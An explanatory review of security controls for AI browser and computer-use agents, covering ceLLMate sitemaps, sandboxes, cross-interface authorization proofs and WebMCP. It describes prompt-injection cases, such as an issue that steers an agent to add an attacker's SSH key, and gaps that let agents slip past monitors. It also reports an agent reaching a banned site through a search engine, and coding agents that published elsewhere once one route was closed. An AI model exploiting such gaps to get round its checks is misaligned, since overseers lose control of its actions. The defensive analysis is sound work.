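Forbidding an agent's navigation command from opening Hacker News may not keep the agent off the site. When Meng and colleagues tried this with the open-source agent Browser Use, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result. The experiment was preliminary and they reported no success rate, but one bypass is enough to show that the rule is incomplete. A developer cannot fix this by adding more rules of the same kind, because no one can list every sequence of inputs that leads to a page.

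Banning certain click positions is no better, since the effect of clicking a position depends on what is on the screen. A harness could check the address bar after each click, but by then the browser has already requested the page.

### Requests and agent sitemaps

Browsers communicate with websites mainly through HTTP. An HTTP request has a method (usually GET to fetch data or POST to submit it), an address, and sometimes a body with more data. On the code-hosting site GitLab, for example, `POST /-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key, a credential that gives its holder access to the user's projects. GitLab's developers know what that request does, but someone has to supply this knowledge to a monitor that covers many websites.

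Meng and colleagues propose that each website publish an agent sitemap, a file that maps its requests to named actions. The site's developers or another trusted party, such as a company's administrator, then write policies about those actions. The table shows part of a sitemap that Meng and colleagues wrote for Amazon, with the rules for a user who lets the agent view the cart, and lets it check out if the total is low enough.

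| Request | Action | Rule for this task |
|---|---|---|
| GET the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST a change to the cart | UpdateCart | Block |
| POST to the address that places an order | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is at most $50 |

For GitLab, they wrote a sitemap of 51 operations by hand, using the site's own list of which code handles which address.

Suppose the user asks the agent to comment on a GitLab issue, and the issue contains an instruction to add the attacker's SSH key:

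1. The hijacked agent opens the user's settings, pastes the key and clicks the button that adds it.
2. The browser prepares the POST request for adding a key.
3. ceLLMate finds the request in the sitemap and looks up the rule for that action.
4. The policy for this task covers only reading and writing issues, so ceLLMate cancels the request, and GitLab never receives the key.

The check works the same way whether the agent clicked the button or pressed Enter, and whatever the button's label was. The check is weaker if the user does want to add a key. The policy then allows the action, and an attacker who gets the agent to paste a different key will succeed unless the policy also compares that key with the one the user supplied.

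### Choosing the policy

A language model first identifies the websites that the user's task names, then selects the smallest set of policies that covers the task on each one. The model receives the task and the policy descriptions but no web content, so a hostile page cannot influence its choice. The user confirms the selection once, and it stays fixed until the user changes it. If the task names no website, as in "purchase a coffee maker", ceLLMate grants no access.

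Meng and colleagues tested this step on 209 tasks for shopping, travel and code-hosting sites, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are now old. Each model chose exactly the right policies in more than 94% of the tasks in every category. The models did less well on 32 shopping tasks where they also had to fill in limits such as a maximum price, getting both the policies and the limits right in 81% to 97% of cases.

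Some errors are safe. One model omitted the policy for renaming a list, so the agent could not have finished the task. Other errors gave the agent more permission than it needed, and then only the user's confirmation can prevent harm. The tasks were also clearer than many real requests, because Meng and colleagues had rewritten them to include the website and realistic constraints.

### A purchase below $50

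The second example needs information that the request does not contain. When a customer places an order on Amazon, the total appears on the checkout page but not in the request. ceLLMate handles the purchase as follows:

1. The user asks the agent to check out if the total is under $50. The model selects the purchase policy and sets its maximum to 50.
2. On the checkout page, a small script from ceLLMate reads the total from the element that the sitemap specifies.
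3. ceLLMate stores the value, because the browser discards the checkout page before it sends the order.
4. The agent clicks the order button, and the browser prepares the request.
5. ceLLMate compares the stored total with 50 and either releases or cancels the request.

The policy as written would let an agent check out two carts at $49 each. To prevent this, ceLLMate can count matching requests and allow only one order.

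Reading the total this way is more reliable than COBRA's method of asking a model to find it in a screenshot, because an advertisement could display a false price. But it makes ceLLMate depend on the page's layout. The sitemap identifies the total as the fourth item in a table, so an extra line for gift wrapping could make ceLLMate read the wrong amount. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers give such elements a permanent label.

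The stored total can also be out of date. If the agent changes a quantity and immediately checks out, the page may still show the old total. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk with a second component that slows down rapid actions. That component does not help if the user adds an item from a phone in the meantime.

### Tests on GitLab

WASP is a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, with 21 attacker goals on copies of GitLab and Reddit. When Meng and colleagues ran its attacks, fewer than 17% succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7% against the other models, so even a weak defence could seem effective. They therefore used 12 scripts to simulate an agent that the attacker controls completely. The scripts directly carried out WASP's goals for GitLab, such as deleting a project, adding the attacker as a collaborator or sending secret access tokens to another site. ceLLMate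 blocked all 12 with a policy that permitted only reading and writing issues.

The result confirms that ceLLMate enforces its policy, but all 12 goals required actions outside that policy. Meng and colleagues left out the Reddit goals because those mostly use permitted actions, such as posting a comment, to publish harmful content.

ceLLMate also made browsing slower. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it and 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries, an increase of 7.25%. With 300 entries the increase was 15%. That is about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per visit, much less than the several seconds a model needs to choose an action.

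### Requests that the monitor cannot interpret

Meng and colleagues write that checking at the HTTP layer gives "complete and stable mediation", because all communication with a site goes through the check. This requires a trusted browser, no malicious extensions, and an agent that cannot change browser settings, open local files or use developer tools. Even under those conditions, some communication escapes the policy.

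Many chat programs and online editors use WebSockets, connections that stay open so the browser and server can exchange messages at any time. The messages often have a format specific to the application, and ceLLMate does not inspect them. A browser could block the connection, but the editor might then stop working.

Other sites send many kinds of operation to a single address. With GraphQL, a common system for such requests, the body specifies whether the request reads a profile or deletes a project. One body may contain several operations, and the monitor has to check each one. Systems differ in how much of the body they pass to the policy. In the system that *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) studies, the web proxy passes on only the destination and the top-level fields, so a recipient's address inside a nested list of messages would never reach the policy.

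If the sitemap omits or misdescribes a request, ceLLMate gives no more protection than the browser already had. COBRA blocks requests that an approved sitemap doesn't list, which is safer but can break the site. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, object that ceLLMate depends on correct policies and puts the burden on web developers. Some website owners may not want to take on this work, particularly if they earn money from showing advertisements to human visitors.

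Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool, MESA, that explores a website and drafts its sitemap. Without human corrections, the drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on various websites and 18 of 26 on a copy of Reddit. Those figures measure whether the agent could do its work, not how many dangerous operations the drafts missed, and a policy cannot restrict a field that the sitemap omits.

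Pages also send requests that nobody clicked for, such as autosaves, advertisements and checks for new messages. The harness could not stop an editor from autosaving a secret after the agent had typed it, but an extension that monitors requests can cancel the save if it is sent as an HTTP request. To keep pages working, though, ceLLMate allows requests to a list of supporting sites, which for Amazon includes an advertising service.

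Even a request to fetch an image can disclose data, because the sender can put the data in the address. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command-line environment for agents, therefore treats every GET request as a possible disclosure. An attacker can use a site on ceLLMate's list to obtain data this way only if they can read what that site receives.

### When the server holds the details

A webmail site might save a draft on its server and send it with `POST /drafts/8841/send`. The request identifies the operation and the draft but not the recipient. It is the same whether draft 8841 is addressed to Anna Berg at the company or to an outsider, which is the same problem as with the two identical dialogs.

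ceLLMate might remember the address from an earlier request that filled in the draft, but the user could have changed it on another device. The result can also depend on a choice made much earlier. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) points out that a valid action can have an unauthorised consequence because of selected options, saved settings or the stage of a process. An order request that contains only a cart number, for instance, may not reveal that the cart includes a subscription.

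To close this gap, a sitemap has to supply three things:

- every request that can change or disclose something, including each operation inside a batch
- the place in the request where each relevant value appears
- a trustworthy source for any relevant value that the request leaves out.

A value on the page, such as Amazon's order total, can still be wrong by the time the server acts, unless the order includes a maximum price. A sitemap can describe a field for that maximum, but only the website's developers can add the field.

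Meng and colleagues overstate ceLLMate's protection when they claim that it blocks all attacks that manipulate the interface. They reason that it never relies on the interface to interpret an action, but the $50 check relies on the checkout page. A policy that allows upvoting also doesn't prevent a deceived agent from upvoting the wrong post.

### Where the data came from

Meng and colleagues chose not to have ceLLMate track how data moves through the agent. If the policy allows comments on issues, a hijacked agent can paste a password into a public comment, and ceLLMate will treat it like any other comment.

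Flowsh labels data to prevent this kind of leak. One of its example policies allows a request if the session has read only trusted data, or if the destination is entitled to the confidential data the session has read. After reading a hostile file and a password, the session could still contact a server entitled to the password, but not a public site. *SPIDES* (2026) applies information-flow control to browser agents.

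A language model mixes information from everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating these flows as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, a cautious system has to assume that anything the agent writes may contain anything it has read, so it would also block many harmless comments.

### Chrome's origin restrictions

Even without a sitemap, a browser can restrict which websites an agent uses. Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing a page on another. An agent that reads one site and types into another can carry data between them despite this policy.

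*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's answer, Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant. Some of these are read-only, and on the others the agent can also click and type. If a page embeds a page from any other origin, Chrome hides the embedded page from the model. The gating function receives no untrusted web content, so a page cannot directly cause it to add an origin. Another check limits URLs that the model writes to known public ones, because an invented URL could contain private data.

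Google's first version tracked only the origins where the agent could click and type. Google launched the agent, auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). At about the same time, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found that Gemini in Chrome read embedded pages from other origins and could enter text when the user asked. An attacker's page with a working prompt injection could combine these abilities to steal data from another site. The researchers carried out the theft in OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, but did not find a working injection for Chrome.

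Berschadski (2026) wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* in August that Google was limiting the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task". He did not mention a separate read-only group, so it is unclear whether Chrome now enforces the full design. A second model vetoes actions that do not fit the user's goal, and Chrome requires human approval for steps such as payments. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?* that Google had extended auto browse to paying subscribers in India by October.

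Stricter separation seems possible without much slowdown. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) presents SOPGuard, which eliminated violations of the same-origin policy in the paper's own benchmark and added 2% to 6% to the running time. But commenting on an issue and adding an SSH key both happen on GitLab, so a rule about origins can't allow one and block the other.

### Desktop programs

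Foerster and colleagues call ceLLMate "a natural fit for browser agents" but argue that desktop agents have "no equivalent protocol layer to intercept". Zingrillo and colleagues' results on OS-Harm, a benchmark that includes desktop applications, support their argument. Of 51 attacks, 21 attempted an unauthorised web request, and COBRA's proxy stopped all of them even when the agent obeyed the attacker. The other 30 used channels that the proxy does not inspect, such as SMTP, and only the fixed plan stopped those.

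A mail proxy would receive every recipient's address, so for email the objection is more about coverage than missing information. Each protocol needs its own proxy, and a program that only changes a local file doesn't go through any of them.

All desktop programs share one layer, the system calls they use to open files and connections. OpenShell, an Nvidia system described in *Airlock* (2026), confines agents at this layer. The Linux feature seccomp traps every attempt to use a network socket, and a separate supervisor decides whether to make the connection. Another feature, Landlock, limits which file paths the agent can access. An outer barrier blocks all network routes except the one to the supervisor.

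Such a sandbox comes close to a reference monitor for rules about files and network destinations. It can keep an agent out of the payroll folder, whatever the agent clicks. But the applications have to run inside the sandbox too. If the agent sends clicks to a mail program outside it, the mail program, like Hardy's compiler, uses its own permissions to open the payroll file.

System calls reveal much less about what a program sends. In *AgentBouncer* (2026), installing a software package and sending data to an attacker look alike at this level, because both connect to an address on port 443 and encryption usually hides the content. AgentBouncer therefore blocks all outside connections except those to its own proxy, which checks the method, address and body of each request. A proxy can read encrypted traffic only if programs accept its certificate. The sandboxes in *Beam Model Technical Report*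 (2026) install such a certificate, but a program that accepts only its developer's certificate will not connect.

With files, the main obstacle is the application's format rather than encryption. Correcting a typo and changing a salary in a spreadsheet both end with the program saving the same file. A mail program may keep a whole folder of messages in one file, so marking a message as read and deleting it can both appear as writes to that file. The kernel can check that the program is allowed to write to the file, but it cannot distinguish the two operations without interpreting the format. This is another semantic gap, between the file system and the application. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) concludes that monitors in the kernel can enforce fixed bans on addresses, paths and calls but cannot determine whether an action fits the user's request.

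*AgentKernel* (2026) combines the two levels. It first evaluates the purpose of a tool call and the origin of its inputs, then gives the kernel a list of system calls that the tool may make. A tool presented as a calendar reader would violate its list if it tried to open the password file. The method suits agents that start a new process for each call. But a mail program that stays open all day needs to write to its message file for almost every task, so a list that allows it to mark a message as read also allows it to delete one.

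## Covering every route to the same effect

An agent that controls a desktop can usually cause the same effect in more than one way. To share a code repository with Anna Berg, it could fill in the Share dialog on the hosting website, type a command in a terminal, call the service's programming interface (API), or write a script that does any of these. A check on the dialog does not cover the command. Complete mediation therefore requires finding every route to an effect and checking each one correctly.

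### Looking for missing checks in Linux

Kernel developers face this problem within a single program. They placed the Linux security hooks by hand at many points in the kernel, and a sensitive operation they overlooked would run without a check. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger searched for such omissions in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (2002), while the hooks were still under development.

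Their method examines the source code without running it. It resembles the type checking that stops a programmer from passing text to a function that expects a number:

1. Each variable that refers to a sensitive object, such as a file or a socket, starts with the label "unchecked".
2. Each function that reads or changes the contents of such an object accepts only objects with the label "checked".
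3. A security hook changes the label from "unchecked" to "checked".
4. The analysis tool, CQUAL, follows the chains of function calls and reports an error wherever an unchecked object can reach a function that requires a checked one.

This method can flag a path that nobody has ever run, which ordinary testing can't do because it covers only the paths that the test programs take.

CQUAL reported 524 errors in four parts of Linux 2.4.9. Most were false alarms, many of them from functions that only initialise an object or count how often it is in use. Excluding those functions reduced the total to 126. Zhang and colleagues found only a couple of exploitable errors and demonstrated an attack on one.

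The attack exploited the way the kernel locked files. A program that wants to lock a file identifies it to the kernel by a number. The kernel looked up the file and ran the security hook on it, but then passed the number, not the file, to a later function, which looked it up again. Between the two lookups, another thread of the same program could make the number refer to a different file. The kernel would then lock a file it hadn't checked, possibly one that the login program also needs to lock. Later kernels included a fix.

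Another finding was that a program can bypass the security hook on file reads by mapping the file into its own memory. The ordinary read call runs the hook every time, but the kernel fetches a mapped file's contents without running it, so the program can keep reading even after the file's security settings have changed. The hook's developers replied that the check on each read was optional and meant only for files that programs had not mapped, and they documented this. A policy that relied on the read hook to withdraw access would not have worked for mapped files.

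The analysis could not prove that the checks were complete. It ignored global variables and could miss some cases where a variable came to refer to a new object. It also started from the researchers' list of 12 kinds of sensitive object and assumed that programs could reach the kernel's data only through them.

### An inventory of routes

A computer-use agent works across many programs, and whoever deploys it rarely has the source code for all of them. In *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) therefore ask the deployer to list the routes to each kind of effect, working backward from the sink to every entry from which a request can reach it. An entry may be a graphical form, a command, an API endpoint, a script or an MCP tool.

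Each record in this inventory lists the entry, the checkpoint and the sink. It also lists the software that translates the request into a standard description of its effect (the normalizer) and the software that makes the final check next to the sink (the commit adapter).

The records come with a graph of the paths that requests can take. The condition for complete coverage is that for every route in the inventory, and for every path π from its entry to its sink,

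V(π) ∩ Cut ≠ ∅.

V(π) is the set of points on the path and Cut is the set of checkpoints, so the formula requires at least one checkpoint on every path. A program can test this by deleting the checkpoints from the graph. If an entry can still reach its sink, some path avoids every checkpoint.

Suppose the Share dialog and a terminal command both change the hosting service's permissions database. Requests from the dialog pass through the checkpoint, but the command uses older code that writes directly to the database. If the graph includes that code, the test finds the bypass, and the deployer can move the command behind the checkpoint or remove it. If the graph omits the code, the test passes even though the bypass remains.

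Any change to a handler, command, normalizer or sink requires a new version of the inventory, and approvals issued under the old version stop working.

### The same effect by dialog and by command

Suppose the user has allowed the agent to give Anna Berg read access to the repository "reports". In the terminal, one line might be enough:

```
repo share reports --user anna.berg --role read
```

In the dialog, the agent clicks Share, types her name, selects Read and clicks Confirm. None of these inputs contains the whole action, so the normalizer has to collect them. In Zhu and Wang's formal model, it responds to each input in one of three ways:

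- It returns a complete effect.
- It waits for more input.
- It rejects the input as malformed, ambiguous or unsupported.

The click on Confirm should produce the same description as the command would. The description's ten fields include the person the agent is acting for, the operation (granting access), the resource (the repository), the recipient (Anna Berg's account) and the sink (the permissions database). The policy examines only the description, so it gives the same result for both routes.

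The normalizer also has to fill in default values. If the agent leaves out the role, the command might grant write access where the dialog would grant only read access. Dropping the recipient would be worse, because sharing with a colleague and sharing with an outsider would then have the same description, and permission for one would cover the other.

Zhu and Wang assume that this translation is correct. For raw clicks and keystrokes, translating correctly is most of the difficulty of monitoring a computer-use agent. The normalizer would have to reconstruct the relevant interface state and recognise when an action is complete, which is hard in an editor with autosave.

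Their implementation starts the graphical route at the form's submit handler, the code that runs when someone submits the form. The normalizer receives the contents as named fields, so the implementation never handles raw input. The version that waits for a series of inputs exists only in the formal model. Starting at the submit handler is sensible because it no longer matters where the agent clicked, but each application then has to supply the handler's data reliably.

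### Prepare, commit and receipt

Even with a correct description, the repository or the user's permission can change before the effect occurs. Zhu and Wang divide the decision into two stages. For the Share dialog, they work as follows:

1. **Prepare.** The checkpoint finds the dialog in the inventory, obtains the description of the effect and compares it with the user's grant. It also considers what the agent has already done.
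2. The checkpoint reads the current state from a trusted source, including the repository's version and which repository the name "reports" refers to. It then issues a ticket for this effect, this route and this state.
3. **Commit.** The commit adapter translates the request again and compares the result with the ticket. It also checks that the state is unchanged and that the grant has not expired.
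4. If everything matches, the adapter uses up the ticket and changes the database in one indivisible step.
5. **Receipt.** The database returns a record of its state before and after the change. The system reports success only if this record matches the ticket.

If someone gives the name "reports" to a different repository between the two stages, the adapter refuses the request. This follows the same idea as delivering a click only if its target has not changed, but at the sink, where the permission is stored.

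When a receipt is lost, the database may still have made the change before the connection failed. The system then reports the outcome as "indeterminate", and the agent has to look up the result instead of resending the request.

The agent may prepare the action in the dialog and then try to finish it with the terminal command. The adapter rejects the command and cancels the ticket, even though the policy would permit the effect by either route. The command needs its own ticket because it may interpret the request differently or add its own defaults. Both tickets have the same request number, which the adapter accepts only once, so the agent cannot carry out one request twice by switching routes.

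An agent's earlier actions matter when two permitted actions together cause a forbidden effect. An agent might read a confidential document through the graphical interface and send its contents to an outsider through an MCP tool. The reference system labels the result of the read and treats any message to an outsider that uses that result as a disclosure. This works only if the label stays attached to the data when it moves between interfaces. Agents that use a screen commonly move data through the clipboard, screenshots and shared files, and Zhu and Wang note that each of these would need its own rules.

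### What the theorems establish

Zhu and Wang prove six theorems about this protocol. In ordinary language, they state that:

- Every effect that the sink accepts through the protocol came by exactly one listed route and matches its description.
- Two routes to the same effect in the same state receive the same decision, but a ticket for one does not work on the other.
- An agent cannot make a forbidden effect permissible by switching interfaces, or by splitting it into steps that the system's rules recognise as a forbidden combination.
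- The sink makes no change if the relevant state or history differs from the ticket, or if the grant has expired.
- Each reported success has one matching receipt, and no request takes effect twice.
- For any finite run, the complete sequence of accepted effects is one that the policy allows.

The last theorem relies on nine assumptions, including correct translation, trustworthy information about the current state, and a sink that checks the ticket and makes the change in one step. The most demanding assumption is that the inventory and graph exactly match the real system. Zhu and Wang give a counterexample in which every path in the graph has a checkpoint, but a software library bypasses them all by reaching the sink through a path missing from the graph.

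A general command line makes this assumption very hard to meet, because an agent can create a new route by writing and running a program. Zhu and Wang advise offering a restricted set of commands or leaving the command line outside the inventory. Leaving it out is safe only if the agent cannot use it to reach the sink. Otherwise the inventory does not match the system, and the theorems do not apply.

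### Tests of a reference model

The reference implementation has 12 families of effects, such as deleting a document or granting access, and five interfaces for each, which makes 60 routes. Zhu and Wang ran 1,732 scenarios through two differently structured programs and recorded 3,464 traces. All had the expected outcome:

- 960 ended in a permitted effect.
- 2,312 ended in a refusal.
- 192 ended in a permitted effect after the agent changed routes and obtained a new ticket.

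They also introduced faults on purpose. The system rejected all 24 faulty inventories and graphs, including some with a path around the checkpoint, and all 720 faulty inputs to the normalizers. In 168 tests of the commit stage, the system worked as intended, refusing stale or altered requests, preventing duplicate effects and reporting lost receipts as indeterminate. A separate checking program accepted every original trace and rejected all 26 sets of corrupted results.

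Zhu and Wang then compared the full protocol with weaker sets of checks on the same scenarios.

| Checks | Scenarios decided correctly |
|---|---|
| A guard on the graphical interface only | 576 (33.3%) |
| One policy shared by all routes | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| The full protocol | 1,732 (100%) |

The shared policy failed in 292 scenarios, in which the agent switched routes with an old ticket, the state changed before the commit, or permitted steps combined into a disclosure. The percentages illustrate how much a guard on one interface can miss, but they do not predict how often a real deployment would fail, because they depend on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers included.

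These tests ran on a model of the protocol, not a deployed desktop. No AI agent took part, and no program had to interpret a screen. All 60 routes in the graph follow one template and pass through a single shared checkpoint. The tests could therefore confirm that the system detects a bypass included in the graph, but not whether a real application contains one that is missing from the graph.

Zhu and Wang also wrote adapters for requests in the formats of two public projects, Magentic-UI and the benchmark WeaveBench. The adapters handled 48 valid and 15 invalid requests correctly, but the researchers did not run either project. They have kept their code and traces private, so nobody else can repeat the tests yet.

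### Sinks that demand a permit

A deployer can reduce the danger from a forgotten route by making the sink reject any request that lacks valid authorization. If the permissions database accepts changes only with a permit from the checkpoint, the old terminal command stops working instead of bypassing the check. The deployer still has to find every way of writing to the database, but there are probably fewer of those than ways of asking for a change.

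Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, built a prototype around such permits. They group actions by effect, so email, a browser and a command line belong together if each can send out the same data. A sink acts only on a single-use permit backed by a chain of signed records that leads back to an original grant of authority. They state in one proposition that if any reachable path to a protected kind of effect bypasses the sink's check, the guarantee fails for that kind of effect, however well the other paths work.

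Zheng and Yang's design also addresses the problem of names such as "Anna Berg". Suppose a policy approves a payment to "merchant:9", and another component later replaces that name with a bank account number. The component's signature identifies who made the replacement but does not show that the account belongs to the merchant. The design therefore requires a separate signed statement from a trusted directory that connects the name to the account.

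In tests that routed every path through the check, none of 2,560 simulated attacks caused a harmful effect. When the researchers removed this requirement, attacks succeeded again in 24 of the 128 classes tested. They constructed all the attacks directly, without a language model, so the results are not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security flaws, all since fixed, in which approvals did not match what the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code finally did. In 12 cases, the product did something that the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the user could not see. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something important had changed, such as a script that someone rewrote after the user approved it. Santos-Grueiro proposes requiring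 one complete and current justification at the moment of the effect, so that a valid part of one approval cannot make up for an expired part of another.

He also tested coding agents whose permission to publish to a production system had been silently withdrawn. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the release service did not check the permission, they published in all 12 runs. When it did, they never published to production, but in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test system instead. Their instructions allowed this, but the result suggests that a capable agent will often take another route when one is closed, so it is risky to leave a forbidden route open. Santos-Grueiro's proofs, which a computer has checked, assume that every protected effect passes through the sink.

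Permits are practical for a company that runs its own database, but an outside service such as Gmail will not require a permit from a customer's checkpoint. The company could instead keep the account's login credentials at the checkpoint and add them only to approved requests. A script on the agent's machine could then contact the service but could not act as the user, unless the agent obtained the credentials elsewhere.

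### Actions that applications declare

Much of the translation problem would disappear if applications offered agents named functions in place of buttons. WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets websites do this. The hosting site could declare a function such as `share_repository(repository, user, role)`, with a description and the type of value each argument accepts. According to Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for web developers, a site can write such a function in JavaScript or add annotations to an existing form. A monitor in the browser could then read the recipient from the function's arguments without interpreting any clicks.

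WebMCP is still experimental. Google began a public trial in Chrome 149. *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that the trial runs through version 156 and that WebMCP also works in ChatGPT's built-in browser. In August, *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were adding WebMCP to live products. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026), dated 2 December, still directs developers to register live sites for a trial in Edge.

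The Web Machine Learning Community Group's specification, *WebMCP*, is a draft outside the W3C's formal standards process, and its details have changed repeatedly. Review notes in the W3C Technical Architecture Group's *Incubation* mention concerns about security and privacy, as well as the view that websites could supply the same information through the accessibility tree.

Phones have similar systems. Apple's App Intents, introduced in 2022, lets an app declare actions that Siri and the Shortcuts app can run. AppFunctions, added in Android 16 in 2025, lets an app offer functions to an assistant that has the necessary permission. In both systems, the operating system passes the call to the app, so the operating system could apply a policy to the arguments first.

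A declared function is only as trustworthy as the application behind it. On an attacker's website, a function called `save_draft` could send the message, just as a button labelled "Cancel" could make a payment. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that sites use `consequentialHint` to mark functions with serious consequences, so that the agent or browser can ask the user to confirm, but a hostile site can leave this hint out. Another hint marks results that may contain text from outsiders, which is useful on an honest site where strangers can post comments.

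### When the screen remains available

Chrome for Developers describes WebMCP as a "progressive enhancement", meaning an addition to a page that also works without it. The page's buttons remain, so an agent that can use both the buttons and the WebMCP functions has two routes to the same effect. If a company's policy stops `share_repository` from adding outsiders but doesn't cover the Share dialog, the agent can still add them through the dialog.

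A harness could refuse clicks and keystrokes on any site that declares functions, but the agent could then do only the tasks those functions support. *Intent to Experiment*, which sets out the goals of the Chrome trial, predicts that site owners will automate "high-value workflows", so many less common tasks may have no function. The agent can lose little ability where the functions are thorough. Baya, which planned entirely with hand-built functions, completed more tasks than an agent that could also use the browser.

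If the company wants to keep the screen as a fallback, it needs a check that both routes share. On a website, the function and the dialog will often send the same request to the server, so a check on that request can cover both. In a desktop program that changes only local files, the developer can put the check in the internal function that makes the change, and have both the button and the declared action call that function.

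The developer of such a program has its source code and could search it for missing checks, as Zhang and colleagues did with Linux. The analysis would report any button, shortcut or declared action that could reach the internal function without passing the check, including ones nobody had thought to list. The developer would have to repeat the analysis for each new version. Zhang and colleagues found that applying their tools to a later Linux kernel took little manual work, apart from sorting out false alarms.
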